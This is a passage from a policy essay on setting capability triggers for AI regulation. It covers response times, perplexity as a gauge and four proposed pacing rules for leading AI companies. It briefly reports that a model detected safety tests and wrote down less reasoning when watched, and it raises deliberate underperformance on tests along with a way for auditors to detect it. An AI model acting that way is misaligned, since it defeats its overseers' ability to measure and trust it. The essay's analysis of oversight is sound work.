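of the dangerous level. If the quantity doubles every five months and a response takes ten, the trigger belongs at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to two and a half months, that trigger gives only five months' warning, and the right place for it is one sixteenth. A trigger therefore still needs a forecast, but of the rate of progress over the next few months instead of an event years away. Forecasters can test that kind of forecast often.

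The response time includes the time needed to take the measurement, and METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for its assessment. Legislators can shorten the rest of the response time by passing the law before the trigger is reached. The Frontier Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, avoids needing a date in another way. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the bill would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would still have to decide what evidence shows that a catastrophe is imminent.

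Measurements of an AI's behaviour may also become less reliable as AI improves. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was in a safety test, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A trigger that depends on such tests could fail to go off when it is most needed.

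### Perplexity as a gauge

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a gauge that does not depend on how an AI behaves in safety tests. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen:

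log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A lower score is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard here, the geometric mean probability the models gave the correct token was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. A later model that scored about 0.76 (47%) began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68 (about 50%), though he does not know what they will be.

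He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. For instance, developers might first have to find a replacement for reading an AI's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not specify a first limit or a date.

Perplexity has a serious weakness as a measure of capability because, as OpenAI acknowledges, training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity score. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have reflected that progress.

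Scores from different companies may not be comparable either, because companies test on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their scores, measured as loss per token, are 1.0 and 1.2. Dividing the loss by the passage's length in bytes instead would remove this difference. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test text and tokenizer, and reported a score of 0.819 for its own model, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

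The threshold is harder to justify than the gauge, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. There is little basis for saying 0.70 is safe and 0.68 is not. The threshold makes more sense as a point at which a company must stop and run new tests. Warning time may also be short, since OpenAI reports a steep acceleration in its scores during 2026, and Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

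Perplexity is therefore not enough on its own to trigger an industry-wide rule, but it could be a useful early alarm inside a single company, alongside tests of what the models can do. Timeline models can help set such an alarm by estimating how quickly a measured quantity might change, but they cannot determine what level is dangerous. Since their forecasts proved badly wrong in 2026, the alarm should have a much wider margin than their median forecast implies.

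### Four ways to slow the leading companies

The AI Futures Project proposes four kinds of rule for pacing American AI development, or controlling when companies reach higher levels of capability. The four kinds differ in how much they rely on forecasts.

| Rule | What auditors must check | Where forecasts matter |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause, for instance by reserving all computing power for customers | How each company uses its computers | When to begin and end |
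| At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | The same, and whether the company publishes the research | When to begin, and when to change the shares |
| Only AIs trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which AI did which work | When to begin |
| A limit on risk, such as 1% a month for each company | Assessors' estimates of the risk | Throughout, because the risk is itself a forecast |

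All but the risk limit use quantities that auditors could check without predicting anything, although a company may disguise research as customer service. The nine-month rule also creates a larger gap when progress is faster. If AI gains 10 points a year on some index, the rule holds the AIs used in research 7.5 points behind the newest ones, and at 30 points a year the gap is 22.5 points. People who doubt a fast takeoff can accept the rule more easily, because it would have little effect if they are right.

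The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin when AI reaches roughly the automated coder milestone, rather than on a fixed date. Observers may disagree about when AI has reached that milestone, so regulators would need a measurable substitute. The Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index to check whether the rules are working, and warns that companies might make their AIs underperform on purpose. Auditors could look for this by training an AI further on the tested tasks and seeing whether its scores jump.

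The limit on risk is the hardest to apply. Three companies that each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months would together run about a 42% risk (1 − 0.99⁵⁴), close to the 40% in the Project's illustration. If the rule slowed progress so that the dangerous stage took 30 months instead of 18, the total would rise to about 60%, unless regulators lowered the monthly limit. To set that limit, they would need to know how long the stage will last, and estimates from takeoff models vary widely.
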